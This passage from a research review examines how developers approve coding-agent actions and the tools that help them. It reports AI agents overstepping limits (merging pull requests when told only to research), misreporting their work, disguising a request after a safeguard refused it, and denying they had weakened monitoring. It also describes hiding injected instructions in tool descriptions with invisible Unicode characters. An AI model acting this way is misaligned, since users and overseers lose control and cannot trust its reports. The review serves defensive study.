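In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and the research panel Prolific. They asked how often the developers approved seven kinds of action, including reading passwords and running destructive commands, without close review. 64% said they often did this for at least one kind.

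Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can miss an action such as sending a password to an outside server, because the action may leave no trace in the finished code. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

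More than half (57%) watched an agent's output and stepped in when needed. Wu and colleagues suggest that these people may review approval prompts less closely, but offer this as a hypothesis for later research. They add that approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable.

Among developers aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people used agents and how long they had been using them. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

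Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Among these respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. About a third checked the file named in the request, the detail that was misleading in the GhostApproval cases.

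The respondents may check less carefully than these answers suggest. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. The developers' behaviour also differed from their stated intentions.

### Approvals without a visible reviewer

A recorded approval doesn't always mean that a person reviewed the changes. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London financial technology startup where Manji is the technical lead. Developers there submit each set of changes as a pull request, which others can review before it is merged into the project's main code. The startup's rules require approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges into the main code between October 3 and 16, 2026, excluding automatic updates by bots, met this requirement.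 But in 71 of them (27%), a coding agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji.

Nobody can now tell whether a person looked at each of those 71 changes. Manji made some of the decisions personally and had an agent pass them on, left others to agents told to review critically, and kept no record of which was which. The figure may therefore include changes that a human read. An auditor who inspected the exact data GitHub stored would still see only a person's approval.

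An engineer approved each of the other 192 merges, but one of the two engineers used agents to read the code and draft reviews, then checked the agents' findings before posting. The engineers rated themselves 3 and 4 on a five-point scale for whether they read and understood every changed line.

In an earlier incident at the startup, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team learned of the merges from a routine query, not from the agent's report. Bashi AI has only three engineers, including Manji, so the 27% is weak evidence about other companies. But any team whose agents use people's accounts could have the same weakness in its records.

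*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger sample of 33,596 AI-generated pull requests to public projects on GitHub. It found no recorded review for 61%, and people visibly took part in reviewing only about 16%. Someone may have read the code without leaving a record, but a comment as short as "thanks" counted as human participation.

In projects with both AI-generated and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-generated ones and 31% of the human-written ones, so AI is not the only reason that many pull requests get no human review. However, about 26% of human comments on AI-generated pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

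Some teams have dropped human code review. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes a team at StrongDM, a maker of security software, whose agents write, test and ship code that no person reads. The team's engineers write the specifications and watch the test scores.

### Why people miss what they can see

A reviewer can overlook a visible problem because of habituation (paying less attention to something after seeing it many times), overload, lack of expertise or misplaced trust. Most studies don't separate these causes.

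The best evidence for habituation comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. However, Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through them fastest from the start. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Researchers observed the same effect with computer security warnings long before coding agents existed.

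The evidence that reviewers are overloaded comes more from surveys than from experiments. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say this, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and doesn't show which causes which.

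Reviewers may miss subtle faults because they lack expertise. About half of the same developers found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Reviewers had similar trouble before AI agents. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird found that they struggled most with understanding the changes they were reviewing. But a lack of expertise probably explains few of the misses in Anthropic's experiment, because the testers were professionals and the commands were clearly dangerous.

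Misplaced trust is harder to demonstrate, because researchers have to show that people relied on an agent when they would have done better not to. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes the closest evidence, a controlled study of expert developers. When the experts received AI-written reviews, their attention shifted and they found more minor problems, but they didn't find more of the serious ones or save any time. A reviewer who starts from an agent's list of problems may search less widely for problems the agent left out.

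People can also trust the permission system too much. In Yan's experiment, one group of participants set their own rules in advance, mostly telling the assistant to ask permission. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, yet felt about as much in control as the other participants. However, 62.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of fatigue and over-reliance on automation among code reviewers.

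### What reviewers do catch

People can also stop an agent at points other than approval prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during a task. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic usage data showing that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to over 40% by their 750th session. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns.

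Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate shift from approving each step to watching for trouble, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Watching also works better for some problems than others. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Developers would have little reason to interrupt an agent whose visible work stayed on course.

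Human review can also be combined with other checks, which helps most if they miss different things. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that it allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Careful reviewers may add much more than these testers did. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude overstepped its instructions. Anthropic warned that the check was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

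Both engineers in Manji's study said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code under review. One ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the project's automated checks had passed. The team fixed the problem before merging the change. This kind of review can also expose an agent's false account of what it did.

Ordinary users also catch agents misreporting what they did. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user did not expect or want. They found 6,623 such failures. In 679 of these, about 10%, the agent had misreported its actions. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but claimed to have changed it.

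The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of different failures. The failures they considered most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and they gave opinions rather than trying to detect failures. When asked for an example of their own, only 36 of the 73 recalled a specific failure, so users' accounts probably undercount failures.

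## Removing hidden characters from agent output

Reviewers miss many things they can see, so it makes little sense to rely on them to catch invisible characters. A program can find those characters and sanitize the text before anyone reads it. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends this for agents' own output as well as for material from outsiders. It warns that direction marks and zero-width characters in an agent's output can mislead reviewers or influence other agents that read the text later.

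### The steps in order

Suppose an agent that is tidying photographs copies the folder name "Family photos" from a web page, and an invisible zero width space comes with it. The agent then writes a command that moves pictures into that folder. On screen the name looks right, but the computer treats it as a different folder from the existing "Family photos". Nobody intended this, and the agent may not have noticed. A program that sanitizes the command would work through five steps:

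1. Keep an untouched copy of the command, in a place the agent cannot change.
2. Decode the text, so that every character appears as a code point.
3. Identify characters that are unexpected in this kind of text.
4. Remove, replace, visibly mark or reject them.
5. Log which characters it found, where they were, and what it did.

Agent output has to be decoded before it is checked, because many data formats let a program write a character as an escape code, a short string of ordinary letters and digits. A filter that searches the undecoded text would find only those letters and digits. *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets*, an internet standard by Bray and Hoffman, says that a rule about permitted characters applies to the decoded content, so escape codes do not get around it.

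Decoding can also go wrong. Some stored values do not correspond to any character, and Bray and Hoffman say software handles one group of them unpredictably, with differences even within a single programming language. If the filter and the approval prompt use different software, they may decode the same output into different texts.

Any search for forbidden words or commands should run again after step four, because deleting a character joins the text on either side of it, which can form a word that was not there when an earlier filter ran.

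### Remove, replace, mark or reject

The four choices in step four have different effects on the folder name:

| Choice | What the reviewer sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Family photos | The reviewer never learns that anything was there |
| Replace with a placeholder | Family� photos | The reviewer cannot tell which character it was |
| Mark | Family[zero width space] photos | Marks clutter text that uses such characters properly |
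| Reject | An error, and no command to approve | Legitimate work stops until the agent rewrites the command |

Removing hidden characters gives the cleanest result, and here it would also fix the agent's mistake. But if the program doesn't keep the original output, removal destroys evidence. To tell whether a model's odd characters are a harmless habit or an encoded message, an investigator needs those characters in their original order.

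Specialists in text standards have advised against silent deletion for years, mostly when discussing invalid bytes. In *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements* (2018), Henri Sivonen of Mozilla complained that the Unicode Standard listed filtering out an invalid unit as one of several acceptable responses. He called it more dangerous than signalling an error or inserting a visible marker. Bray and Hoffman call silent deletion of invalid text "a known security risk" and consider only rejection and placeholders reasonable. A zero width space is valid, so this advice does not strictly cover it, but deleting one carries the same risk of joining two pieces of text and also loses information.

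Removing hidden characters does the most harm when a program removes them from the command it displays but not from the command the computer runs. The reviewer then approves "Family photos" while the computer uses the name with the extra character, a mismatch caused by the removal. The computer should run the same version of the command that the reviewer sees.

In commands and file names, rejecting or marking hidden characters is usually better than removing them, because an unexpected character can change what happens and an agent can easily write the command again. Rejections should also be logged. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview disguised a request after a safeguard refused it, and an investigator could recognise such a sequence only if both attempts were recorded. In ordinary prose, marking is enough. If the text goes to another AI model, hidden characters might carry instructions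 that the second model follows, so removing them is sensible as long as the original is kept.

### Why one blocklist is not enough

The simplest way to do step three is with a blocklist, a fixed list of characters to look for. OWASP offers one with 13 code points, nine that affect text direction and four that have no width. It recommends flagging these characters rather than deleting them, and also scanning code changes for invisible characters and lookalikes more generally.

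Filtering out those 13 characters would not be a complete defence, because most invisible characters are not among them. The filter would also flag legitimate messages, since the 13 include the joiner that holds a family emoji together and the non-joiner that Persian spelling requires.

In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) looked for characters that readers would not see, so that authors could mark their documents with them and find out whether someone had trained a model on those documents. They displayed each of the 235 code points that Unicode classes as "control" or "format" in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. They discarded any that produced a mark or disturbed the layout, which left 130.

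The 130 characters are ten times as many as OWASP lists, but the count is still incomplete. Variation selectors, which choose between different forms of the character before them, are also normally invisible but fall outside the two categories Li and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues also caution that "invisibility may be context-dependent", since some of the 130 produce a shape or a gap in certain browsers and editors.

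The results of their tests with PDF files varied with the font and the viewer. With one font, only 20 of the 130 characters stayed invisible and could still be extracted. With another font, only two did. When the researchers copied text out of the first file, two PDF viewers preserved all 20 characters, Acrobat Reader preserved six and Firefox none. An investigator who pastes text from a PDF into an analysis program may therefore lose the evidence, which is another reason to keep the original file.

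Ordinary data cleaning can leave hidden characters in text, so it cannot replace a security filter. Li and colleagues rebuilt six pipelines that developers use to prepare training data. Five removed none of the 130 characters, and the sixth removed seven. This is not really a failure, because the pipelines are meant to discard junk and duplicates.

Different cleaning steps also remove different things. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, studied watermarks made of lookalikes and invisible characters in 40 language varieties, and worked out what each common step would erase:

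| Step | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Standardising how accented letters are stored | Almost nothing |
| Copying and pasting with a tool that drops zero-width characters | Zero-width characters |
| Replacing stylistic variants with plain characters | Variants such as extra-wide letters |
| Detecting and undoing mixed alphabets | Letters borrowed from another alphabet |
| Applying Unicode's table of lookalikes | The lookalikes in the table |
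| Combining the table with removal of ignorable characters and replacement of variants and unusual spaces | All the watermarks in the study |

Only the combined treatment in the last row removes everything, but it also damages legitimate text. For example, replacing stylistic variants turns 10² into 102. This makes the treatment useful for producing a second copy that a program can search or compare, but a poor way to prepare text for people to read.

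Rules that consider a character's surroundings work better than either a short list or a total ban. Freytag and colleagues propose making misplaced invisible characters visible, and a program could check several of their rules. The same invisible character twice in a row is almost always misplaced, except for the tag characters used in some flag emoji. A Korean filler character is misplaced unless it is next to Korean text. A deprecated character is misplaced anywhere. Freytag and colleagues want the criteria to be clear-cut and easy to test, and expect to refine them in later versions of the standard.

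Rules can also vary with the kind of text. A company whose commands are all in English could reject every invisible character in a command while allowing them in messages to customers. A company with Persian file names could not be so strict, because Persian spelling uses an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner.

### Detecting lookalikes

Lookalike characters need a different method because they are visible and, by themselves, ordinary. A Cyrillic а is normal in a Russian word and a problem only in an otherwise Latin word. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a technical standard known as UTS 39, describes methods for finding lookalikes. It deals mainly with identifiers, names that must refer to exactly one thing, such as web addresses, account names and variable names in a program.

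The first method looks for names that mix scripts. The program lists the scripts each character can appear in, then checks whether all the characters in the name share a script. If they don't, the name is mixed. Digits and most punctuation belong to every script, so they never cause a name to fail.

The second method compares names. The program converts each name into a "skeleton" in which every group of lookalikes has a single representative. In simplified form, it puts the characters in the order in which they would appear on screen, separates accents from letters, drops ignorable characters, and swaps each remaining character for its group's representative. Two names X and Y count as confusable if and only if

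skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y).

The two methods catch different things, as the standard's own examples with the word "Circle" show:

| Version of "Circle" | Fails the mixed-script check? | Same skeleton as the Latin word? |
|---|---|---|
| Latin and Cyrillic letters together | Yes | Yes |
| Cyrillic letters only | No | Yes |
| Latin letters, with the digit 1 for the l | No | Yes |

The skeleton catches all three, but only if the program has the genuine name to compare against. In the photograph example, a program could compare the folder name in the agent's command with those already on the disk and warn if two different names look the same. If the agent invents a name that doesn't resemble any on the disk, the program will find no match.

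UTS 39 also defines six restriction levels, from names that use only basic Latin characters, digits and punctuation to names with no restriction. One of the middle levels allows Latin with one other widely used script, but not with Cyrillic or Greek, which share many letter shapes with Latin. A team could apply the strictest level to commands and a looser one to customer names.

The Unicode Consortium says confusability "cannot be an exact science" because it depends on the font and on which scripts the reader knows. If A resembles B and B resembles C, the skeleton method also counts A and C as confusable, even if no reader would mix them up. A search for words that could have a lookalike in another script would flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. Even names that do mix scripts can be innocent, such as "Toys-Я-Us".

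The lookalike table's coverage is also uneven. The table starts from single characters, so it misses some cases where two whole sequences look the same. The standard gives the example of a Tamil word that can be stored in two ways that look identical on common platforms. Nemecek and colleagues describe the table as sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indian scripts, so it may protect a reviewer working in Hindi less than one working in English.

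The table also changes. For Unicode 18.0, the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced "significant revisions" to the table, so a program with an old copy will miss some pairs that a newer copy catches. Anyone who stores skeletons has to recompute them after an update. A skeleton should never replace the original text, because it can mix scripts in a way that no longer works as a name.

### A test with tool descriptions

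It is less clear how well these defences work together, because few people have tested them on the text that agents' users approve. One such test concerns the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. A tool's supplier sends a name, a description and a list of the inputs the tool accepts. The user typically sees some of this once, in an approval window, and the model receives it on every turn.

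Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tried eight ways in which a malicious supplier could place instructions in this material. He checked each against a simple text filter, which raised an alarm only if the text contained both a commanding phrase and a sensitive term, and against a simulated approval window:

| Result | Techniques, out of 8 |
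|---|---|
| Reached the model | 8 |
| Passed the text filter | 4 |
| Passed the filter and did not appear in the approval window | 1 |

One of the four techniques that passed the filter used invisible characters. The filter standardised the text before searching it, but work by Nemecek and colleagues suggests that this kind of standardisation leaves such characters in place. The other three used visible text. Two looked like settings rather than commands, and one relied on a misleading tool name. A perfect filter for hidden characters would therefore have stopped one of the eight techniques.

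Rashidi, the study's only author, tested the approval window without human participants or commercial products. He simulated the window by stripping invisible characters from the text, so text hidden with them was bound to disappear. He argues separately that mainstream programs have no shapes for these characters and show nothing. That is plausible for most software, but Language Log's readers found exceptions. The study is better evidence of what happens if a window silently drops these characters than of how many windows do.

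Rashidi repeated the test with three software libraries for building tool servers, and each technique gave the same result with all three. Two of the libraries come from the same official toolkit, and the third uses that toolkit's message format. The filter and the simulated window were also the same each time. The matching results therefore mainly show that all three libraries pass descriptions on unaltered, so protection has to come from somewhere else. Rashidi did not test whether any model would obey the instructions.

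He mainly recommends that an approval window show a visible placeholder for any character it cannot draw, or refuse the tool description until someone has cleaned it up. This would help equally if the text came from the agent. He also wants the software to ask for approval again whenever a description changes, because in his test a supplier could alter a tool's description after the user had approved it, and the protocol did not require new approval.

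Finally, Rashidi ran the text filter on 25 harmless tool descriptions, and it flagged none. He wrote the descriptions himself to be typical and does not present the result as a real-world rate. Even if they had been a random sample, zero flags out of 25 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence. Agents work at such a scale that a far lower rate can overwhelm reviewers.

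### What false alarms cost

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's agents write a million messages, and 2% of them contain legitimate invisible characters, such as those in emoji and Persian words. One other message contains invisible characters that somebody should investigate.

If the filter flags every message with an invisible character, it produces 20,001 alerts, only one of which matters. Checking them all at one minute each takes about 333 hours.

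Now suppose the filter recognises normal uses, such as a joiner between the parts of a standard emoji, and wrongly flags only 0.01% of all messages. A reviewer can then check the 100 false alarms and the suspicious message in under two hours. To reach that rate, the filter has to recognise 99.5% of the legitimate cases.

More generally, let N be the number of harmless messages, f the share of them that the filter flags, k the number of suspicious messages and s the share of those that it catches. The proportion of alerts worth investigating is

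ks / (ks + fN).

When suspicious messages are very rare, fN makes up nearly all of the denominator, so cutting false alarms by a factor of 200 makes each alert almost 200 times as likely to be real.

The example assumes that the better rules still catch the suspicious message, and they might not. But reviewers can also miss the message in a long list of alerts. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and a reviewer would read the twenty-thousandth alert less carefully than the first. Even if the rules missed the suspicious message one time in five, they would improve the chance of finding it as long as the shorter list made a reviewer more than 1.25 times as likely to recognise it. The untouched copies make a miss less harmful, since the company can improve its rules and search the old messages again.

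Real rates will vary widely. A team that writes only English code may see almost no legitimate invisible characters, while a Persian translation service would find them in most of its messages. Filtering lookalikes is no easier, since at the 5.2% rate that Ozaman found in human-written Kazakh, a million messages would produce 52,000 alerts. A company can measure its own rate by running a proposed filter over past messages before reviewers see any alerts.

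### Ordinary words

None of these methods checks whether a sentence is true. The agent's false report about the duplicate photographs would pass the filter, match no skeleton and leave no changes in the log. So would Mythos Preview's "rehearsal" note and the OpenAI agent's denial that it had weakened its monitoring.

OWASP describes a related problem in code review, where agents often change files that nobody asked them to change and reviewers who focus on the requested work miss the other changes. OWASP calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' code, though it cites no figures. It advises reviewers to check every changed file and not to approve anything based only on the agent's description.

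## Tools that show reviewers the real action

A reviewer who can't rely on the agent's description needs another view of what the agent is doing. Developers have built tools that show the raw record, improve the rendered view, or provide a summary or verdict from a second AI model.

### Warnings in compilers, editors and code-hosting sites

The simplest tools keep the ordinary display and add a warning where the display could mislead. Many began as responses to Trojan Source and are now on by default. The Rust compiler rejects direction-changing characters in comments, according to Rust's *TEXT_DIRECTION_CODEPOINT_IN_COMMENT*. Cargo, Rust's package manager, gained similar checks in May 2026 for the file that describes a package. Lo (2026), in *Add deny-by-default text_direction_codepoint lints*, kept the checks for comments and quoted text separate because these characters can have legitimate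 uses in quoted text.

GCC, a compiler for C and other languages, is more permissive. By default, it warns only about direction marks that are not properly closed, according to GCC's *Implement warning for Unicode bidi override characters*. The developers added the warning even though they did not consider the problem a compiler bug.

Code editors can warn reviewers about deceptive characters before anyone compiles the code. Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) introduced highlighting, on by default, for uncommon invisible characters and for characters that people could confuse with basic Latin ones. According to the release notes, this does not detect every deception, and they recommend Restricted Mode for unfamiliar code because it highlights everything outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and common symbols. The highlighting was off by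 default in Markdown, a simple text format often used for agents' instructions and reports, so reviewers of those files should check the setting.

GitHub's first warning (*Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, 2021) covered only text that changes direction. In May 2025, GitHub added a warning for files with hidden text in general, which it said could be interpreted differently from how it looks, "especially by AI" (GitHub, 2025). The warning shows that a file contains hidden characters, but a reviewer has to open the file in another editor to see them.

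Both products were already supposed to reveal more than direction marks when Aikido reported that neither had shown GlassWorm's hidden program. A line without a warning may therefore still contain hidden text.

A warning also has to tell the reviewer what is wrong. James Fuller, a contributor to the data-transfer program curl, tested his colleagues by replacing one letter of a web address with a lookalike, as part of a larger cleanup of scripts. No human reviewer or automated check caught the change. In *detecting malicious unicode* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), curl's lead developer recreated a similar change on GitHub, which marked the address as changed, but the old and new versions looked identical. Gitea, another code-hosting platform, flagged the new character as unusual.

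Fuller's test covered one change in one project, but the reviewers were his colleagues doing their ordinary work. The curl team has since added an automated check that rejects non-ASCII characters outside a short list of permitted sequences and files. This is practical for curl because most of its files are plain ASCII. GitHub said on the day of the post that it was working on a fix.

Warnings can also be false alarms. In *Invisible Unicode warning for footnote in README*, the Bitbucket user osep_redmine (2023) reported an alert about invisible characters that could have "unexpected and malicious results". The only character it highlighted was a harmless no-break space at the end of a footnote, which the user suspected Bitbucket's own formatting software had added.

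### Unicode's guidance on source code

The Unicode Consortium brought together a group of experts to work on how tools display source code. Their specification, *Unicode Source Code Handling* (UTS 55, 2024), advises the designers of programming languages, editors and review tools.

One example in the Unicode Consortium's UTS 55 is a loop that appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from the first letter to the last. The stored order is the reverse, so the loop never runs. The line contains no invisible characters; ordinary Hebrew letters are enough to change the order on screen. Banning direction marks would therefore not solve the problem, and the Consortium recommends against a ban. Boucher and Anderson preferred rejection, but UTS 55 suggests only a warning when a mark's effect extends from one part of the code into another.

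UTS 55 instead asks editors to display code according to its structure:

1. Split each line into its parts, such as names, numbers, quoted text and comments.
2. Arrange those parts in one direction throughout the file.
3. Apply the usual rules for Hebrew or Arabic only inside each part.

A comment displayed this way cannot rearrange the code next to it. Visual Studio Code has implemented nearly all of this method since version 1.66.

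UTS 55 also recommends an option to show invisible characters, as long as the characters still affect the surrounding text as they normally would. In one example, an Arabic sentence in a program says that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google. If an editor shows symbols for the sentence's two invisible characters but ignores their effect, the sentence appears to say that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. Revealing the raw record carelessly can therefore make the rendered view less accurate.

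The Unicode Consortium calls it "ill-advised" to highlight individual lookalike characters, because people who write in other alphabets would get so many false alarms that they would turn the feature off. Visual Studio Code originally did this, but later stopped highlighting characters whose neighbours are visibly in another script. UTS 55 instead recommends the skeleton comparison from UTS 39, which checks whether two names look alike. A simple editor can do this within one file, and the Rust compiler does it across a whole package. A compiler that knows which names a line can refer to could avoid warning about lookalike names in unrelated parts of a program.

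Reviewers also read code in emails and terminals, which usually display it without analyzing the program's structure. UTS 55 describes how to adjust the direction marks in the code so that it displays correctly there. This works only for programming languages that permit the marks between parts of a line.

All of these measures improve the rendered view. They would have helped with Fuller's altered address, but not with the command that the owner of the photographs couldn't understand.

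### "What you see is what you sign"

Designers of digital signatures faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. A digital signature covers the bytes of a document, but the person signing reads a rendered view of them. If the two differ, someone can sign a contract without having seen its real terms. Kain, Smith and Asokan warned about signed electronic documents in 2002. In a 2008 paper, Jøsang and AlFayyadh developed the principle "what you see is what you sign", which requires the content on the screen to match the content that the person signs.

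Hardware wallets, small devices that authorise cryptocurrency payments, apply this principle. Each wallet has its own screen, and a secure chip sends the payment details directly to that screen. Malicious software on the owner's computer can change what the computer displays, but not what the wallet displays.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) applies the principle to AI agents in response to the Lies-in-the-Loop attack. The principle is harder to follow with agents for two reasons. First, the agent often writes the description that the user reads, so the description may come from the adversary. Second, a command may need interpretation before a person can judge it, whereas a payment is easy to understand once the amount and recipient are on the screen.

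### Consent Integrity

Weng uses the term "Consent Integrity" for the property that an approval system should have. The design assumes an adversary who knows how the safeguards work and controls everything the agent thinks, writes and does. Weng has prompt injection and tampered models in mind, but the assumptions also cover a model that became misaligned in training.

A trusted program called a mediator stands between the agent and the computer. It handles each action in four steps:

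1. **Observe the action.** The agent has no way to run a command, change a file or use the network except through the mediator.
2. **Describe it independently.** The mediator works out the effects from the action itself. It looks for dangers such as permanent deletion, access to passwords and contact with outside servers. The agent's own explanation may appear too, but with a label saying that it is untrusted.
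3. **Show the description through a protected channel.** The agent cannot alter this channel, cover it or answer the prompt itself.
4. **Permit only the approved action.** The mediator calculates a digital fingerprint of the action it described, and refuses to run anything with a different fingerprint.

In the photograph example, the agent might describe its command as removing duplicates. The mediator's prompt would show the full command, with both folders, and a notice that it permanently deletes files. If the agent then tried to run a different command under the same approval, the fingerprints would not match.

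No program can work out the effects of every command. When the mediator can't, it marks the command "uninspectable" and asks the user anyway. Weng wants the mediator never to let a dangerous action through as if it were safe, even if it sometimes can't explain one.

Weng built a prototype of the parts that describe actions and check fingerprints, and tested the descriptions on two public collections. One documents ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, which Weng turned into 1,330 commands. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use. Weng's figures give this breakdown:

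| Mediator's response | Documented abuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt that marks the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90.0% of the abuses, but for most of these it could show the user only that the command's effects were unknown. It also prompted for 95.9% of the normal commands, so a user would not be able to judge from the appearance of a prompt alone whether a command was dangerous. A prompt that names a danger is more useful, since such prompts were over three times as common for abuses as for normal commands.

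These rates probably overstate the burden in daily work. The collection of normal commands covers 6,503 tools and counts each example once, while a developer uses a few familiar tools repeatedly. The prototype marked 83.4% of the normal commands uninspectable only because the tool was not on its list of trusted programs.

The main trade-off is in how long to make this trust list. A longer list means fewer prompts, but people can abuse trusted programs, and every abuse that passed silently used one. Shortening the list catches more abuses but triggers prompts for nearly everything, which encourages the habituation seen in Anthropic's experiment. When Weng improved the analysis by adding rules for recognising certain file changes and password access, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. However, Weng doesn't think a mediator that only examines actions before they run can escape the trade-off.

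Weng describes eight of the 133 abuses that passed (10.0%) as harmless steps, such as creating a folder. Another 104 wrote files to places that the prototype did not consider dangerous, and 21 were clearer failures of the analysis.

Weng did not test whether people understand the prompts. If users rejected flagged abuses at the same rate as Anthropic's testers rejected a plainly dangerous command, 13.6%, they would stop about 12% of the abuses in the collection. A prompt that names the danger may well do better, but that would need testing with people.

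The larger gap is that Weng assumed the first and third steps instead of building them. The prototype did not intercept everything an agent did, had no protected channel to the user, and never ran with a commercial agent. An agent with any other way to run a command would bypass the mediator. The measurements therefore show only how well a program can describe commands, and the security of a finished approval system remains untested.

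In a smaller test, the prototype let none of 22 deceptive cases pass silently, but Weng acknowledges having written both the cases and the prototype. Weng also reports that an earlier version scored perfectly on its own test cases while missing common abuses.

Of the tools in this section, Weng's mediator comes closest to showing an ordinary user the raw record. It shows the user a prompt with the actual command and a translation produced by fixed rules, so the user does not depend on a summary from the agent or any other model.

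### Running the command first

Even an exact copy of a command may not show its effects. A developer might ask an agent to clean up a project and rebuild it. The standard cleaning command runs instructions from a file in the project, so the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, use this example to introduce Caper, a system that approves commands according to what they do. The team, at Singapore Management University, published it in October 2026. Caper works as follows:

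1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with no network connection, records what the command does, and keeps the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report on changed files, attempted connections, output, and access to passwords or other protected data. The report also says what it leaves out.
4. A separate AI model, the approver, compares the effects with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
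5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. SABER contains 682 ordinary development requests that could lead an agent to cause harm. The team built the second set from an earlier one called YoloFS. It has 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and 102 safe twins with the same request and command but a harmless tool. These are some of the results:

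| System | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-damage tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | Not applicable |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, judges commands from their text and the conversation. When the team replaced it with Caper inside Claude Code, harm on the hidden-damage tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, with the same agent and approver model. This is a fairly direct comparison between judging a command by its text and by its effects. However, the tasks favour Caper because the team designed them so the command text would not reveal the damage. Caper's smaller advantage on SABER is probably a better guide to everyday work.

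Reporting a command's observed effects mattered most for avoiding false alarms. Without the report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins and still let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. When the model had to predict the effects from the command's text and the files it used, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. It could tell most of the dangerous tasks from the safe ones only when it had the report.

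The approver did even better when it saw only the command and the report, without the conversation. Harm fell to 1.0%, and the approver blocked none of the twins. It may judge better without the agent's account, but the difference is only about seven tasks, and the team ran each task once. The user also never wanted the hidden damage in these tasks. In ordinary work, an approver needs to know the request to tell an intended deletion from an unwanted one.

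YoloFS also records changes to files, but it shows them to the agent after the command has run and relies on the agent to undo any damage. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. A misaligned model would be an especially poor choice for this job because it might want to keep changes that a user would reject.

Caper adds little delay or expense. A typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and running commands in the isolated environment added about half a second for each command allowed and 1.5 seconds for each one blocked. The models cost $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 without the report. The more important drawback is that the agent safely completed fewer tasks on SABER, 48.6% with Caper compared with 57.4% without any approval, partly because it declined or paused more often.

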